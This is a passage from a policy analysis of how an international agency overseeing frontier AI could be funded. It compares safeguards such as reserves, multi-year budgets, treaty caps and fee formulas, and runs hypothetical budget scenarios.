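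Member states don't always attend in sufficient numbers or agree on a budget. In spring 2025 the IOPC Funds' Assembly fell short of its quorum of 61 states, and a substitute council dealt with the agenda, according to Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds*. Managing IP's *WIPO General Assemblies fail to agree budget* reports that WIPO's members failed to agree on a budget in 2013 and had to meet again in December. Under WIPO's founding treaty, the previous budget continues in such cases, so a deadlock can't close the agency.

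No assembly had a legislature's power to make companies pay. The CDM solved this by withholding its service. It used to collect fees after issuing the credits, and unpaid fees reached $60.9 million in August 2018. Since June of that year, projects have had to pay before the staff look at a request, and the backlog has fallen to $46.4 million. This method suits bodies that provide something their payers want. The IOPC Funds have nothing to withhold from a refinery, so they depend on governments to report the oil and on national courts to enforce the debt.

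The assemblies that govern these bodies also could not cover lost fees as a treasury could. The European Patent Organisation's founding convention obliges member states to make special contributions if fees fall short, but the Clean Development Mechanism had only its reserve. When its fees collapsed, its Board cut staff and spent savings, the two options it had.

Assemblies also failed to provide independent oversight of the fees, because the overseers had a stake in them. Patent offices share the EPO's income, fees reduce what governments contribute to WIPO, and countries with carbon projects sat on the CDM's Board. Congressional subcommittees had a similar stake in the SEC's fees until Congress matched the fees to the appropriation. Among these five fee-funded bodies, only the IOPC Funds have a comparable rule.

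An assembly of member states can be harder to turn against a regulator than a parliament. A narrow majority in Congress was enough to cut the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding cap. A government that wants to punish the IAEA for an inspection can pay its own contribution late, but it has to win over many other governments to cut the agency's budget. The need for broad agreement protects the IAEA from sudden cuts, but it also kept the budget flat for almost twenty years.

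## Choosing safeguards for an international AI agency

No international agency to oversee frontier AI exists yet, but governments and AI companies made several proposals for one in 2026. They cover testing and standards in some detail but barely address funding. Anyone designing the agency has to look elsewhere for funding ideas, then work out which of the five safeguards would still function without a legislature.

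### What governments and companies have proposed

In May, OpenAI backed a global body to govern AI. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, told reporters that the United States should lead the body and that China could be a member, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). He compared it to the IAEA and suggested forming it by linking the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation with other countries' AI safety institutes. In a newspaper article in July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar case for a forum that makes AI "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Neither proposal, as reported, includes a way to fund the body. Before Lehane spoke, White House officials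 had indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

On September 21, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission called on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, help verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The full text, published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains nothing about funding. Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) that 21 countries had signed by the next day, but that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not.

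The plans that have advanced furthest are national or private. In July, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Google DeepMind's head Demis Hassabis, called for a US standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulatory body. It would test frontier models before release, under federal oversight, and could coordinate a slowdown among developers. Hassabis expected its funding to "likely mostly come from industry", because it would need highly paid staff and a lot of computing power. Within a week, the US government was considering something similar, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers a federal agency with the power, from the agency's first day, to block a model's release, Axios' *Behind the Curtain*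 (2026) reports.

The federal plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, Stan reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to set up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI themselves. It would have no government oversight and could start by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Neither report explains how the authority would enforce its standards.

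A national body is subject to a legislature, so Congress could tie a US agency's fees to an appropriation, as it did for the SEC. A private body answers to its members, who can cut its fees or leave. Neither kind of body would bind developers in other countries. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, notes that strict US rules might become a world standard for commercial models, but a government could still build a dangerous model for its own military.

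### What the funding ideas would pay for

*A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) compared the budgets of 20 existing international organisations in an early attempt to estimate the cost of an international AI agency.

| Main function of the organisation | Curl's estimate of the yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5m–$50m |
| Political coordination | $50m–$500m |
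| Enforcing standards | $50m–$500m |
| Managing systemic risks and crises | $100m–$1bn |
| Joint research | $1bn–$10bn |
| Sharing the benefits of AI | $1bn–$10bn |

The institution that the 21 countries describe would mainly enforce standards. Curl suggests such a body could charge for audits. If 45 companies each paid about $200,000 a year, it would collect $9 million, which he rounds to $10 million. That would cover between 2% and 18% of the cost, so on these figures fees could only supplement state funding. The estimates are rough because none of the 20 organisations tests AI models. Testing on the scale Hassabis has in mind would probably raise the cost towards the top of the range.

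Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a much larger charge. Each leading company would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year, into a shared AI Assessment Fund. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so no company could reward a lenient assessor with more work. This addresses assessors' dependence on the companies they assess, but the fund itself would still depend on the industry's spending. Koivula and Tlaie consider it an advantage that the fund would grow automatically with AI development. That makes it an open levy with a budget elasticity of 1, so if assessors' findings led companies to halve their investment, the money for assessments would halve too.

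A one-off payment would avoid this. *An IAEA for AI* (cknoll, June 2026), an open letter to two authors at Anthropic, proposes that the company contribute about $1 billion to found an agency that would verify limits on AI development. A third party would hold the money in escrow until an unspecified number of other contributors had joined. Companies would also have to contribute to be recognized as legitimate frontier developers. The letter compares the danger of capture to worries about the Gates Foundation's influence at the World Health Organization (WHO), and notes that the danger would be greater if the agency regulated its own donor.

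Escrow would stop Anthropic from being the only donor, but it would not settle what the donors get in return. The letter lists "a hand in writing the rules" among their rewards. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a paper by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, proposes instead that the rules defining "safe" and "tested" be funded entirely with money from outside the industry. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, and independent institutions would carry out the tests. The paper compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers who paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

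Letting industry money pay for tests but not for writing standards is easier to defend than banning it altogether. A developer that pays for the computing power used in tests gains little influence over what counts as a pass, as long as other people write the test. But the budgets for testing and standards have to be separate. If a single account paid for both, a company that threatened to stop paying for tests could still put funding for the staff who write the standards at risk.

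### New York's charge on frontier developers

New York has already enacted a funding rule for AI oversight in its RAISE Act. The act reached its final form on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Loring's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that it covers developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that these developers must register by January 1, 2027, with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and that registration is open.

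*Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires the department to charge large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" for the cost of administering the law's obligations. The total charge depends on that cost, so growth in the developers' revenue would not in itself raise their combined bill. A large frontier developer that has not paid its share is barred from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state.

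The section does not cap the costs or specify what the shares should be proportional to. If five developers registered and the office cost $10 million, equal shares would be $2 million each, while shares based on revenue could put most of the bill on one company. The department already has some discretion of this kind. Under Counsel Stack's *Assessments to defray operating expenses of the department*, insurers pay in proportion to their premiums, but the department's head divides the cost of supervising banks and virtual currency firms in whatever way seems "just and reasonable". The law also has a sound method of collection, in which the department estimates the year's costs, normally collects them in four instalments starting just before the year begins, and credits or refunds any overpayment.

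An international agency could copy almost all of New York's approach except the sanction. New York can shut a developer out of its own market, but an agency can do so only if governments pass laws providing for it.

### Why AI is a hard case

A rule like New York's would leave an international agency with very few payers. If eight developers shared the cost equally, each would pay 12.5%, about the share of the Office of Thrift Supervision's budget that Washington Mutual paid. The agency would then struggle to absorb the loss of any one of them.

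Most of those developers are also in one or two countries. The United States could refuse to pay, tell its companies not to pay, or block the agency's access to their models. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic had to withdraw two models in June 2026 after the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to them. A similar order could stop an agency with foreign staff from testing a model, however well funded the agency was.

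Rapid growth rules out an open levy on computing power, whose yield could rise nearly 100-fold in five years. Unlike most international bodies that charge fees, this agency might also have to tell its payers to stop development. Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI will advocate international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop". A slowdown would reduce the fee base, anger the developers' home governments and give the agency more to verify at the same time.

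### Member states in place of a treasury

When fees go to a national treasury, the safeguard depends on the legislature to decide what the regulator may spend, the treasury to cover any shortfall, and the courts to make companies pay. For an international agency, an assembly of member states can take over the vote on spending, but the member states themselves still have to cover shortfalls and make companies pay.

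In the simplest arrangement, the assembly fixes the total budget and divides it among the members as assessed contributions. Each government then decides whether to recover its share from developers on its territory. The agency never collects money from companies itself. If it orders a slowdown, each member's contribution stays the same, so the agency's budget elasticity is zero.

It matters how the members divide the total. The IAEA sets each country's share mainly by national income. Curl prefers a measure tied to the organisation's work, as at the International Maritime Organization, where countries pay according to the tonnage of their merchant fleets. For AI, the equivalent would be to charge countries for their computing power, at the same rate everywhere. The table compares the two methods for a budget of $200 million, using invented shares. Country A has 25% of the members' assessed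 income and 70% of their computing power, and country B has 4% of the income and 2% of the computing power.

| | Scale based on income | Same fee rate everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| A owes | $50m | $140m |
| B owes | $8m | $4m |
| Cost to A's developers per 1% of world computing power | $0.7m | $2m |
| Cost to B's developers per 1% of world computing power | $4m | $2m |
| Share of the budget lost if A withholds | 25% | 70% |

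The uniform rate is fairer to developers, but it gives country A control of most of the budget. If each government recovered its whole contribution from its developers, the income scale would make developers in B pay more than five times as much as those in A for the same computing power. B could avoid that by paying part of its bill from general taxes. For an agency that may have to slow A's industry, the income scale is clearly better, because unequal fees are a smaller problem than losing 70% of the budget.

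Country A might also charge its developers more than it owes and keep the difference. Its finance ministry would then gain whenever the industry grew, as Congress's subcommittees did from the SEC's fees before 2002. A treaty could require any government that charges developers to use a budget-first levy that raises only the contribution it owes. New York's charge already works this way, except that the total is the cost of a state office. The agency could not enforce the rule against an unwilling government, but it could publish what each government collected and paid, which would at least show which ones were making money from the levy.

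The agency could instead collect the fees itself and use them to reduce members' contributions, which governments would like at first. Suppose fees at a fixed rate bring in $120 million of the $200 million budget and governments pay the other $80 million. If the industry grows by half, fees rise to $180 million and governments pay only $20 million. If a slowdown halves the fees, governments pay $140 million. Although the approved budget stays at $200 million, the governments overseeing the agency now save money when the industry grows and pay more when the agency restrains it. WIPO's members have the same financial interest in patent filings.

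This flaw disappears if the assembly fixes the industry's part as well as the total. Developers would owe $120 million every year, with the rate set to raise that sum, and governments would owe $80 million. Governments would pay the same amount whether the industry grew or slowed, unless developers left or refused to pay.

An independent trustee could take over another of a treasury's jobs, holding the money, as the World Bank does for several environmental funds. Governments or companies would pay the trustee a year in advance, and the trustee would release the approved amount to the agency each month. If a government stopped paying in protest, the agency's income would be affected only a year later, when the dispute might be over. A trustee can't make anyone pay, though, and it can't release money it hasn't received.

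Member states can therefore replace a treasury only if they pay. Curl recommends flexibility for members in difficulty, as CERN, the European physics laboratory, showed when it suspended Greece's fees during the country's debt crisis. He also wants penalties for other members that don't pay, and notes that the UN suspended Lebanon's voting rights in 2023. Such penalties would be much less effective against the United States or China, because the agency would need their permission to inspect most of the developers it was created to oversee. Altman's forum has a better sanction in principle, since a country that broke the rules could lose access to advanced AI, but this would have little effect on a country whose own companies make it.

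The arrangement should therefore hold for most members, but it is weakest for the most important one. Basing contributions on members' income, with a limit of about 25% on any member's share, would reduce the damage if the arrangement failed for that member, and requiring payment in advance would delay the damage.

### A cap in the treaty

A national budget cap relies on a legislature to set and revise it. A treaty can also set a cap, which would be harder for governments to change than the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's cap was for Congress. If every amendment needs ratification, a government that dislikes one of the agency's decisions cannot quickly lower the cap.

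Fixing the agency's budget in the treaty would be dangerous in a field that changes this fast. A sum that looked generous when governments signed might pay for only a fraction of the necessary testing by the time the treaty came into force. It would be better to put the figure in an annex that a two-thirds majority of the assembly could change. Cuts would take effect only after a year, so a coalition that wanted to punish the agency would need broad support and patience. Increases could apply at once, so the assembly could respond to a new danger in a single meeting.

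Only a fixed sum would work, because a percentage of industry revenue would tie the agency's budget to industry growth again. A limit on each payer's share could leave the agency short of money. If no developer may pay more than 20%, the agency needs at least five developers able to pay that much, and a merger or a departure could leave it with four. The treaty would have to specify who pays the remaining 20%, and member governments are the obvious candidates.

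So a fixed cap should hold, but it adds little to an assembly vote on the budget. Its main use is to reassure governments and developers that the assembly will not let costs grow unchecked.

### A budget for three years

An international assembly can fix an agency's budget for several years, just as a legislature can. WIPO's members already approve its budget two years at a time. If they can't agree on a new budget, the old one continues, and the same rule would protect an AI agency from a deadlock between rival powers.

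However, an assembly can't guarantee that its members will pay. National parliaments usually vote on contributions one year at a time, so Congress could still withhold a quarter of the funding for a three-year total that the United States had approved in the assembly. The assembly's vote sets what the agency may spend and what each member owes, but not when they will pay.

Companies can make longer commitments than parliaments can. Nguyen and colleagues propose agreements for a US body that pair several years of funding from each developer with access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that the developer cannot quietly withdraw either. An international agency could use the same contracts for industry-funded testing. A developer in a serious dispute might withdraw both at once, but an advance payment to the trustee would at least protect the funding, and the loss of access would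 be public.

Because the AI industry is growing so fast, each budget should probably last no more than three years, and the treaty should set the renewal dates and require a single outside review of the workload.

### A reserve the agency already holds

An international agency would need a larger reserve than a national regulator backed by a government. But a reserve is the only one of the five safeguards that requires no one else's cooperation once it is funded.

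The size of the agency's reserve should depend on the largest member's share of the budget as well as on forecasting errors. Under the IAEA's rule on arrears, a member with a 25% share could withhold half a year's spending before it lost its vote, and one with a 70% share could withhold almost a year and a half of spending. The reserve should therefore cover at least half a year's spending, even with the income scale. A full year's would be safer for an agency that might anger two large members at once.

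The proposed $1 billion seed would be more than enough to start with, since it would pay for enforcing standards for two years at the top of Curl's cost range or 20 years at the bottom. Invested at a 4% return, it would bring in $40 million a year without anyone's approval. The trustee would have to keep it out of technology shares, because a fund invested heavily in AI companies would lose value when the agency restrained them.

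Even a one-time gift from a company the agency will regulate needs strict terms. Curl cites a proposal by the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas to require a minimum number of donors and limit how much of a programme any one of them may fund. With a 25% limit, Anthropic could not give its $1 billion until other donors had given $3 billion, far more than a reserve requires. Four donors giving $50 million each would meet the same limit and cover a $200 million budget for a year. The treaty should also forbid further gifts after the founding, because staff who hoped for a second donation would have a reason to keep the donors happy.

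The surplus rule doesn't need a legislature either, since the treaty can require the agency to carry any excess forward and forbid the assembly to spend it on anything else. Crisis spending is harder to handle because the agency, unlike a national regulator, has no legislature to approve it or object afterwards. A small committee of the assembly could release money within days, as long as no member could veto a payment for inspecting its own developers.

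### A formula in place of a rate-setter

Having a separate body set the fee rate relies on a legislature to appoint that body, hear complaints and correct its mistakes. An international agency's assembly could do this only in theory, because member countries would argue for whichever fee base suited their own companies. A country whose developers earned large revenues from relatively little computing power, for example, would strongly oppose a fee on revenue.

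The best substitute is a formula in the treaty, like the one used for the IOPC Funds' oil levy. Governments do not report reliably for that levy, and an AI agency would probably have the same problem.

The choice of fee base could make the problem worse. The open letter proposes that advanced chips prove when a training run has exceeded a set amount of computing power, without revealing what the run contained. An agency that verifies such limits most needs accurate figures for computing power, and charging fees on the same figures would give every developer another reason to understate them. Audited revenue is a safer base, although a developer that belongs to a large technology group could shift its AI revenue elsewhere in the group, and a government laboratory may have no revenue at all. To reduce disputes, the treaty could place developers in three or four size classes with a set share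 for each, and an outside auditor could assign the classes every year.

The formula should work as long as someone other than the agency and its members checks the figures. An arbitration panel would also have to hear developers' complaints, as the EU's courts do when platforms dispute their fees.

### Whether states should pay for everything

Some of these difficulties would disappear if no industry money reached the agency. Governments could easily afford to fund it themselves. Split equally among the 21 countries that signed the September call, a $200 million budget would come to less than $10 million each. Britain alone had budgeted £100 million for its AI safety institute by 2024, according to Curl. FINRA's record, as Kahn describes it, is another reason to be cautious about industry funding. Critics have long accused FINRA of favouring the firms that pay it. In the first year that it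 could label high-risk brokerages as restricted, it labelled none, although a consultancy that works on securities lawsuits counted at least 13 candidates. That does not prove that the fees were the reason, and the consultancy's clients may gain from a harsh view of brokers.

States also gain from the industry's growth, through taxes, jobs and military supplies. Even countries without a frontier developer want cheap access to the technology, and the September call was for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access". Government funding can also make an agency as timid as company funding can. More than 75% of the WHO's budget comes from voluntary contributions, and some observers thought it declared the coronavirus emergency late for fear of losing Chinese funding.

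The WHO's experience is evidence against voluntary contributions more than against state money, and Curl concludes from it that assessed contributions and the agency's own income should be enough for its core work. The wider objection is weaker than it seems, because governments that profit from AI would sit in the agency's assembly and press it to be lenient whoever paid its bills. Industry funding would add a second source of pressure without removing the first. It would not make the agency less dependent on the developers' home country either. In the example above, country A controls 25% of the budget when governments pay by income, but if developers paid by computing power, it could cut off 70% by forbidding its companies to pay.

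There are two better arguments for keeping the agency industry-funded. The first is fairness, since taxpayers in Kenya or Moldova have little reason to pay for risks that companies elsewhere create. The second, from *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, is that an industry-funded body could offer market wages without government salary limits. But those limits come from a body's rules, not its funding source, so a treaty could let a state-funded agency set its own salaries. Fairness is the stronger argument, though governments can satisfy it by recovering their contributions from their own developers.

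States should therefore fund the work of setting standards and deciding whether to slow development. Developers can pay, through the trustee, for tests of their own models, with the total fixed by the assembly. If they stopped paying, the agency would have to run fewer tests, but it could still make rules and act on what it already knew.

### Ranking the five safeguards

The ranking puts first the safeguards that depend least on anyone's later goodwill and add most to the others.

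| Rank | Safeguard | Substitute for the legislature | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Multi-year budget | Assembly vote, with the old total continuing in a deadlock | Renewal dates fixed in advance |
| 2 | Reserve and surplus rule | Founding capital held by a trustee | At least half a year's spending, and no later gifts |
| 3 | Treasury deposit | Member states pay fixed contributions and recover them at home | No member pays more than about 25% |
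| 4 | Separate rate-setting | Treaty formula and an outside auditor | A fee base that developers can't easily hide |
| 5 | Cap | Fixed sum in a treaty annex | Increases easier than cuts |

The multi-year budget comes first because the other safeguards separate the agency from the industry's growth only if someone has fixed the total. It is also the one that existing assemblies have shown they can manage. The reserve comes second because it is the agency's only protection on the day a large member stops paying. Without lasting income, though, even a well-filled reserve would only postpone the agency's closure.

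Treasury deposit ranks third for an international agency because the money would still depend on annual votes in a few national parliaments, and those votes would be least reliable just after the agency had ordered a slowdown. It would rank first in a country with a working legislature. The formula ranks below it because the agency needs one only for the fees that developers pay directly. A cap does least, since the assembly already limits spending when it votes on the budget.

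If the United States and China both joined and paid a year in advance, fixed contributions would become the most valuable safeguard, and the agency could do without direct fees. If neither joined, the countries that signed the September call could still pay for an agency, build its reserve and write standards. They could test American or Chinese models only with the developers' consent, and would have to pay for the tests themselves unless the developers offered to pay.

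## Testing a complete funding design with numbers

A hypothetical agency, with every input assumed, shows how these safeguards work together. All its income comes from fees on frontier developers, which makes it more exposed than an agency that governments partly fund. An assembly of member states approves its budget.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Budget in year 1 | $200m |
| Growth of the budget | 5% a year |
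| Fee base in year 1 | $100bn of frontier developers' revenue |
| Change in the fee base | Doubles in years 2, 3 and 4, then falls 40% |
| Open levy | 0.2% of revenue |
| Percentage cap | 0.25% of revenue |
| Cost of the agency's work | Equal to the indexed budget, unless a shock changes it |
| Reserve | One year's budget |
| Largest host state | Its developers earn 60% of the revenue |

The starting base is realistic. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at a rate of $105 billion a year by August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Their revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, so three doublings in a row would be a slowdown. The 40% fall has a parallel outside AI. After March 2020, US agencies' revenue from dedicated user fees was about 39% below its average for the previous three years,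 according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021).

### Five years of growth and decline

| Year | Fee base | Open levy income | Budget-first income | Budget-first rate | Most the 0.25% cap allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100bn | $200m | $200m | 0.200% | $250m |
| 2 | $200bn | $400m | $210m | 0.105% | $500m |
| 3 | $400bn | $800m | $221m | 0.055% | $1,000m |
| 4 | $800bn | $1,600m | $232m | 0.029% | $2,000m |
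| 5 | $480bn | $960m | $243m | 0.051% | $1,200m |

Over the five years, the open levy raises $3.96 billion for work that costs $1.11 billion.

The percentage cap never limits either levy. By year 5 it is almost five times the budget-first total. It would limit that total only if industry revenue fell below about $97 billion, 80% less than in year 5, which is when a budget cut would do the agency the most harm. A fixed cap of $250 million would have stopped the open levy's growth in the second year.

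If the agency saved the extra money, as a defender of the open levy might propose, each additional $1 billion of industry revenue would still add $2 million to its savings. It would have $2.85 billion by the end of year 5, enough to pay for nearly 12 more years at that year's cost. If it spent the extra money instead, it would have to cut spending by 40% in year 5. GAO's *Federal User Fees* (2013) warns that an agency's costs don't necessarily fall in proportion to its fees.

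The budget-first figures also depend on officials forecasting the base correctly. After three doublings, officials might expect a fourth, to $1.6 trillion, and set the year 5 rate at 0.015%. If actual revenue were $480 billion, that rate would raise only $73 million, or 30% of the budget. The reserve would cover the missing $170 million, but that would leave only $73 million in it for any other problems.

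Charging developers on the previous year's audited revenue avoids this. In year 5 the agency would divide its $243 million budget by the $800 billion that developers earned in year 4 and bill them 0.03% of that revenue. The IOPC Funds already charge oil companies on past figures. However, a developer whose business collapses may be unable to pay a bill based on a better year. Recalculating the rate more often is a less complete remedy. The US Federal Communications Commission recalculates the charge that funds telephone and internet subsidies every quarter, but GAO reports that it still collects more or less than expected because it relies on projections.

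### Three shocks in year 5

The next table adds three shocks to the fall in revenue. Each lasts a full year, and officials have already recalculated the budget-first rate for the smaller base. The figures exclude money from the reserve.

| Shock in year 5 | Open levy income | Budget-first income | Cost of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $960m | $243m | $243m |
| An ordered pause halves the base | $480m | $243m | $243m |
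| The host state withholds payment | $384m | $97m | $243m |
| The workload triples | $960m | $243m | $729m |
| All three together | $192m | $97m | $729m |

The open levy covers the cost of the work under any one of these shocks, because 0.2% of such a large industry is far more than the agency needs. The objections to it are therefore its effects on officials' incentives and developers' bills, and the cuts that follow if the agency has grown to match its income.

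### The agency orders a pause

If the agency ordered a pause that halved the base, the open levy would bring in $480 million less. That would pay for 1,600 jobs if each cost $300,000 (another assumption). Under the budget-first levy, the agency would lose no revenue because the rate would double from 0.051% to 0.101%.

The higher rate would affect developers differently. One with revenue of $48 billion, a tenth of the base, owes $24 million before the pause. If its revenue halves along with everyone else's, it still owes $24 million. If the pause leaves its revenue unchanged, its share of the base doubles and its bill rises to $49 million. It may gain customers from its rivals, but the agency should still expect complaints from developers that have done nothing wrong.

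Even the expectation of lower fees can disrupt an agency. US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which depends almost entirely on application fees, expected applications to fall by about 61% in fiscal year 2020, according to the Migration Policy Institute's *USCIS Budget Implosion Owes to Far More than the Pandemic*. It planned to put nearly 70% of its staff on unpaid leave. The agency avoided this in August 2020, after revised estimates showed a surplus of more than $230 million, according to the National Immigration Forum. The fall in applications was not the only cause, because the agency had serious budget problems before the pandemic. But a budget-first levy with a reserve would have made the plan much harder to justify.

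### The host state withholds payment

If the host state refuses to let its developers pay, the agency loses 60% of $243 million, or $146 million a year. A short formula shows how long the reserve lasts:

months of cover = 12 × reserve ÷ the payer's annual fees

12 × $243 million ÷ $146 million = 20 months

A 60% share is not extreme. Epoch AI found that the United States held about three-quarters of the world's AI chip cluster performance in May 2025. A single company could do almost as much damage as a state. Anthropic reportedly accounted for $65 billion, or 62%, of the $105 billion in You and Bye's estimate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure for October.

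A large member's refusal to pay is a realistic risk for an international body, so a reserve of a year's budget may not be excessive. The US Patent and Trademark Office was aiming for three months of operating costs, which would last this agency only five months against the same refusal. GAO did criticise US agricultural inspectors over their reserve target, but because they had based it on risks GAO considered largely unrealistic, including a complete halt to inspections.

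The United States owes 22% of the United Nations' regular budget, according to The Hitavada's *‘UN risks going broke by Aug end’* (2026). The United Nations reported that by October 2025, US arrears stood at $1.5 billion and the UN had borrowed its entire Working Capital Fund. In July 2026, the UN's controller said that its cash would run out at the end of August. China had not paid in full either. The United States paid $725 million in September, a week before the General Assembly, according to Sputnik Brasil's *EUA pagam US$ 725 milhões à ONU para reduzir dívida, afirma porta-voz* (2026). A 25% limit on any member's share would not have prevented this crisis, because the US share was already below it, so the UN also needed a larger reserve.

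The Center on International Cooperation's *Financing the United Nations* (2026) concludes that only member states can improve payment discipline, though it advises the secretariat to base its budgets on realistic assumptions about who will pay.

The invented agency could ask its other payers to cover the whole gap. Their rate would rise from 0.051% to 0.127%, still below their year 1 rate, but their bills would be two and a half times as large. The host state would also lose nothing by refusing, while its competitors would pay more. If the formula spread half the gap among the other payers and the reserve covered the rest, their bills would rise by 75% and the reserve would last about 40 months. If fees were also paid a year in advance, the agency could continue for a little over four years, longer than one US presidential term.

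The surplus rule also needs to account for payers who refuse to pay. For 75 years the UN had to credit unspent budget money to its members, even when the money was unspent because members had never paid it. On June 30, 2026, the General Assembly approved a four-year trial in which the UN returns only unspent money it holds, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). Under the old rule, the UN would have had to return $420 million in January 2027, about 13% of its 2026 regular budget.

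The same rule would ruin the invented agency if it had no reserve. When the host state withheld $146 million, the agency would have to cut its spending by that amount. Its accounts would then show $146 million unspent, which it would deduct from the next year's bills. It would charge developers $109 million towards a budget of $255 million, and would receive only $44 million if the host state still refused to pay. A surplus rule should therefore count only cash the agency has received.

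### The workload triples

If the work triples, it costs $729 million and the fixed budget pays for a third of it. An agency that could run 90 model evaluations a year would need 270, so it would have to leave 180 models untested or test all of them much less thoroughly.

An open levy would cover the whole cost in this case, but only because revenue happened to be high enough. If the agency ordered a pause and had to verify that every developer complied, the levy would bring in $480 million for work costing $729 million.

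A rule that reopens the budget when work exceeds the forecast by 25% would take effect immediately. If an outside reviewer needed six months to confirm the cost, doing all the work during that time would cost an extra $243 million and use up the whole reserve. If the assembly then raised the budget to $729 million a year, the fee rate would be 0.152%, still below the rate in year 1.

Letting the agency draw only half the reserve during a review would be safer. The agency could then do two-thirds of the work and still have $122 million left. However, the host state's 60% share of the new budget would be $438 million a year, so if that state stopped paying, the remaining reserve would cover its missing payments for just over three months. When the assembly triples the budget, it also has to decide how to enlarge the reserve.

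Extra money may not produce more testers quickly. GAO notes that government agencies can change their number of contractors faster than their number of employees, and that an agency working at full capacity cannot handle a surge. The AI agency could sign contracts in advance with outside laboratories that do not depend on the developers for work.

### A checklist for any draft

Anyone can use the same questions to test a draft law or treaty. The answers in the table use the year 5 figures and the reserve and surplus rules described above.

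| Question | Open levy | Budget-first levy with a reserve | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains from one more dollar of fees? | The agency | Next year's payers | The agency or its overseers may keep a surplus |
| What does a restrictive decision cost the agency? | $480m if revenue halves | Nothing before the next settlement | The budget is a percentage of industry revenue |
| How long does the agency survive the loss of its largest payer? | As long as its savings last | 20 months | The reserve would run out before the agency could replace the payer |
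| What happens if the workload triples? | Income changes only if revenue does | A review can raise the budget after six months | The budget can't change before the settlement ends |
| Who can change the formula, and by what majority? | Whoever sets the rate | Two-thirds of the assembly | The agency can redefine the base, or one state can veto any change |

The first two questions matter even if officials are honest. ACUS's *User Fees* (2023), from a US government body that advises on agency procedure, recommends that Congress and agencies consider whether a fee could distort an agency's decisions or appear to. A developer that had just lost a case could easily blame the fee, and the agency would struggle to prove otherwise.

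The question about changing the formula applies to definitions as well as rates. When customers buy AI services through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the part it receives, as You and Bye explain. Suppose customers pay $10 billion and the cloud provider keeps $2 billion. At the year 1 rate of 0.2%, the developer would owe $20 million under Anthropic's method and $16 million under OpenAI's.

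The majority required to change the formula should make it hard to punish the agency but still possible to correct a mistake. In an assembly of 21 states, a simple majority is 11 votes and two-thirds is 14. A two-thirds requirement lets any eight states block a change, whereas unanimity would let the host state block it alone. The UN's surplus rule shows how long a harmful formula can last even when an assembly has the power to change it. ACUS recommends that lawmakers specify any periodic review of a fee and whether the authority to charge it expires. For an international agency, a fixed review date is safer than an expiry date, which would let a state end the agency's funding just by delaying the renewal.

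The AI Assessment Fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose fails on the first two questions because it is an open levy. New York's charge on large frontier developers passes both but does badly on the last question, because the department that supervises the developers can choose how to divide the charge among them.
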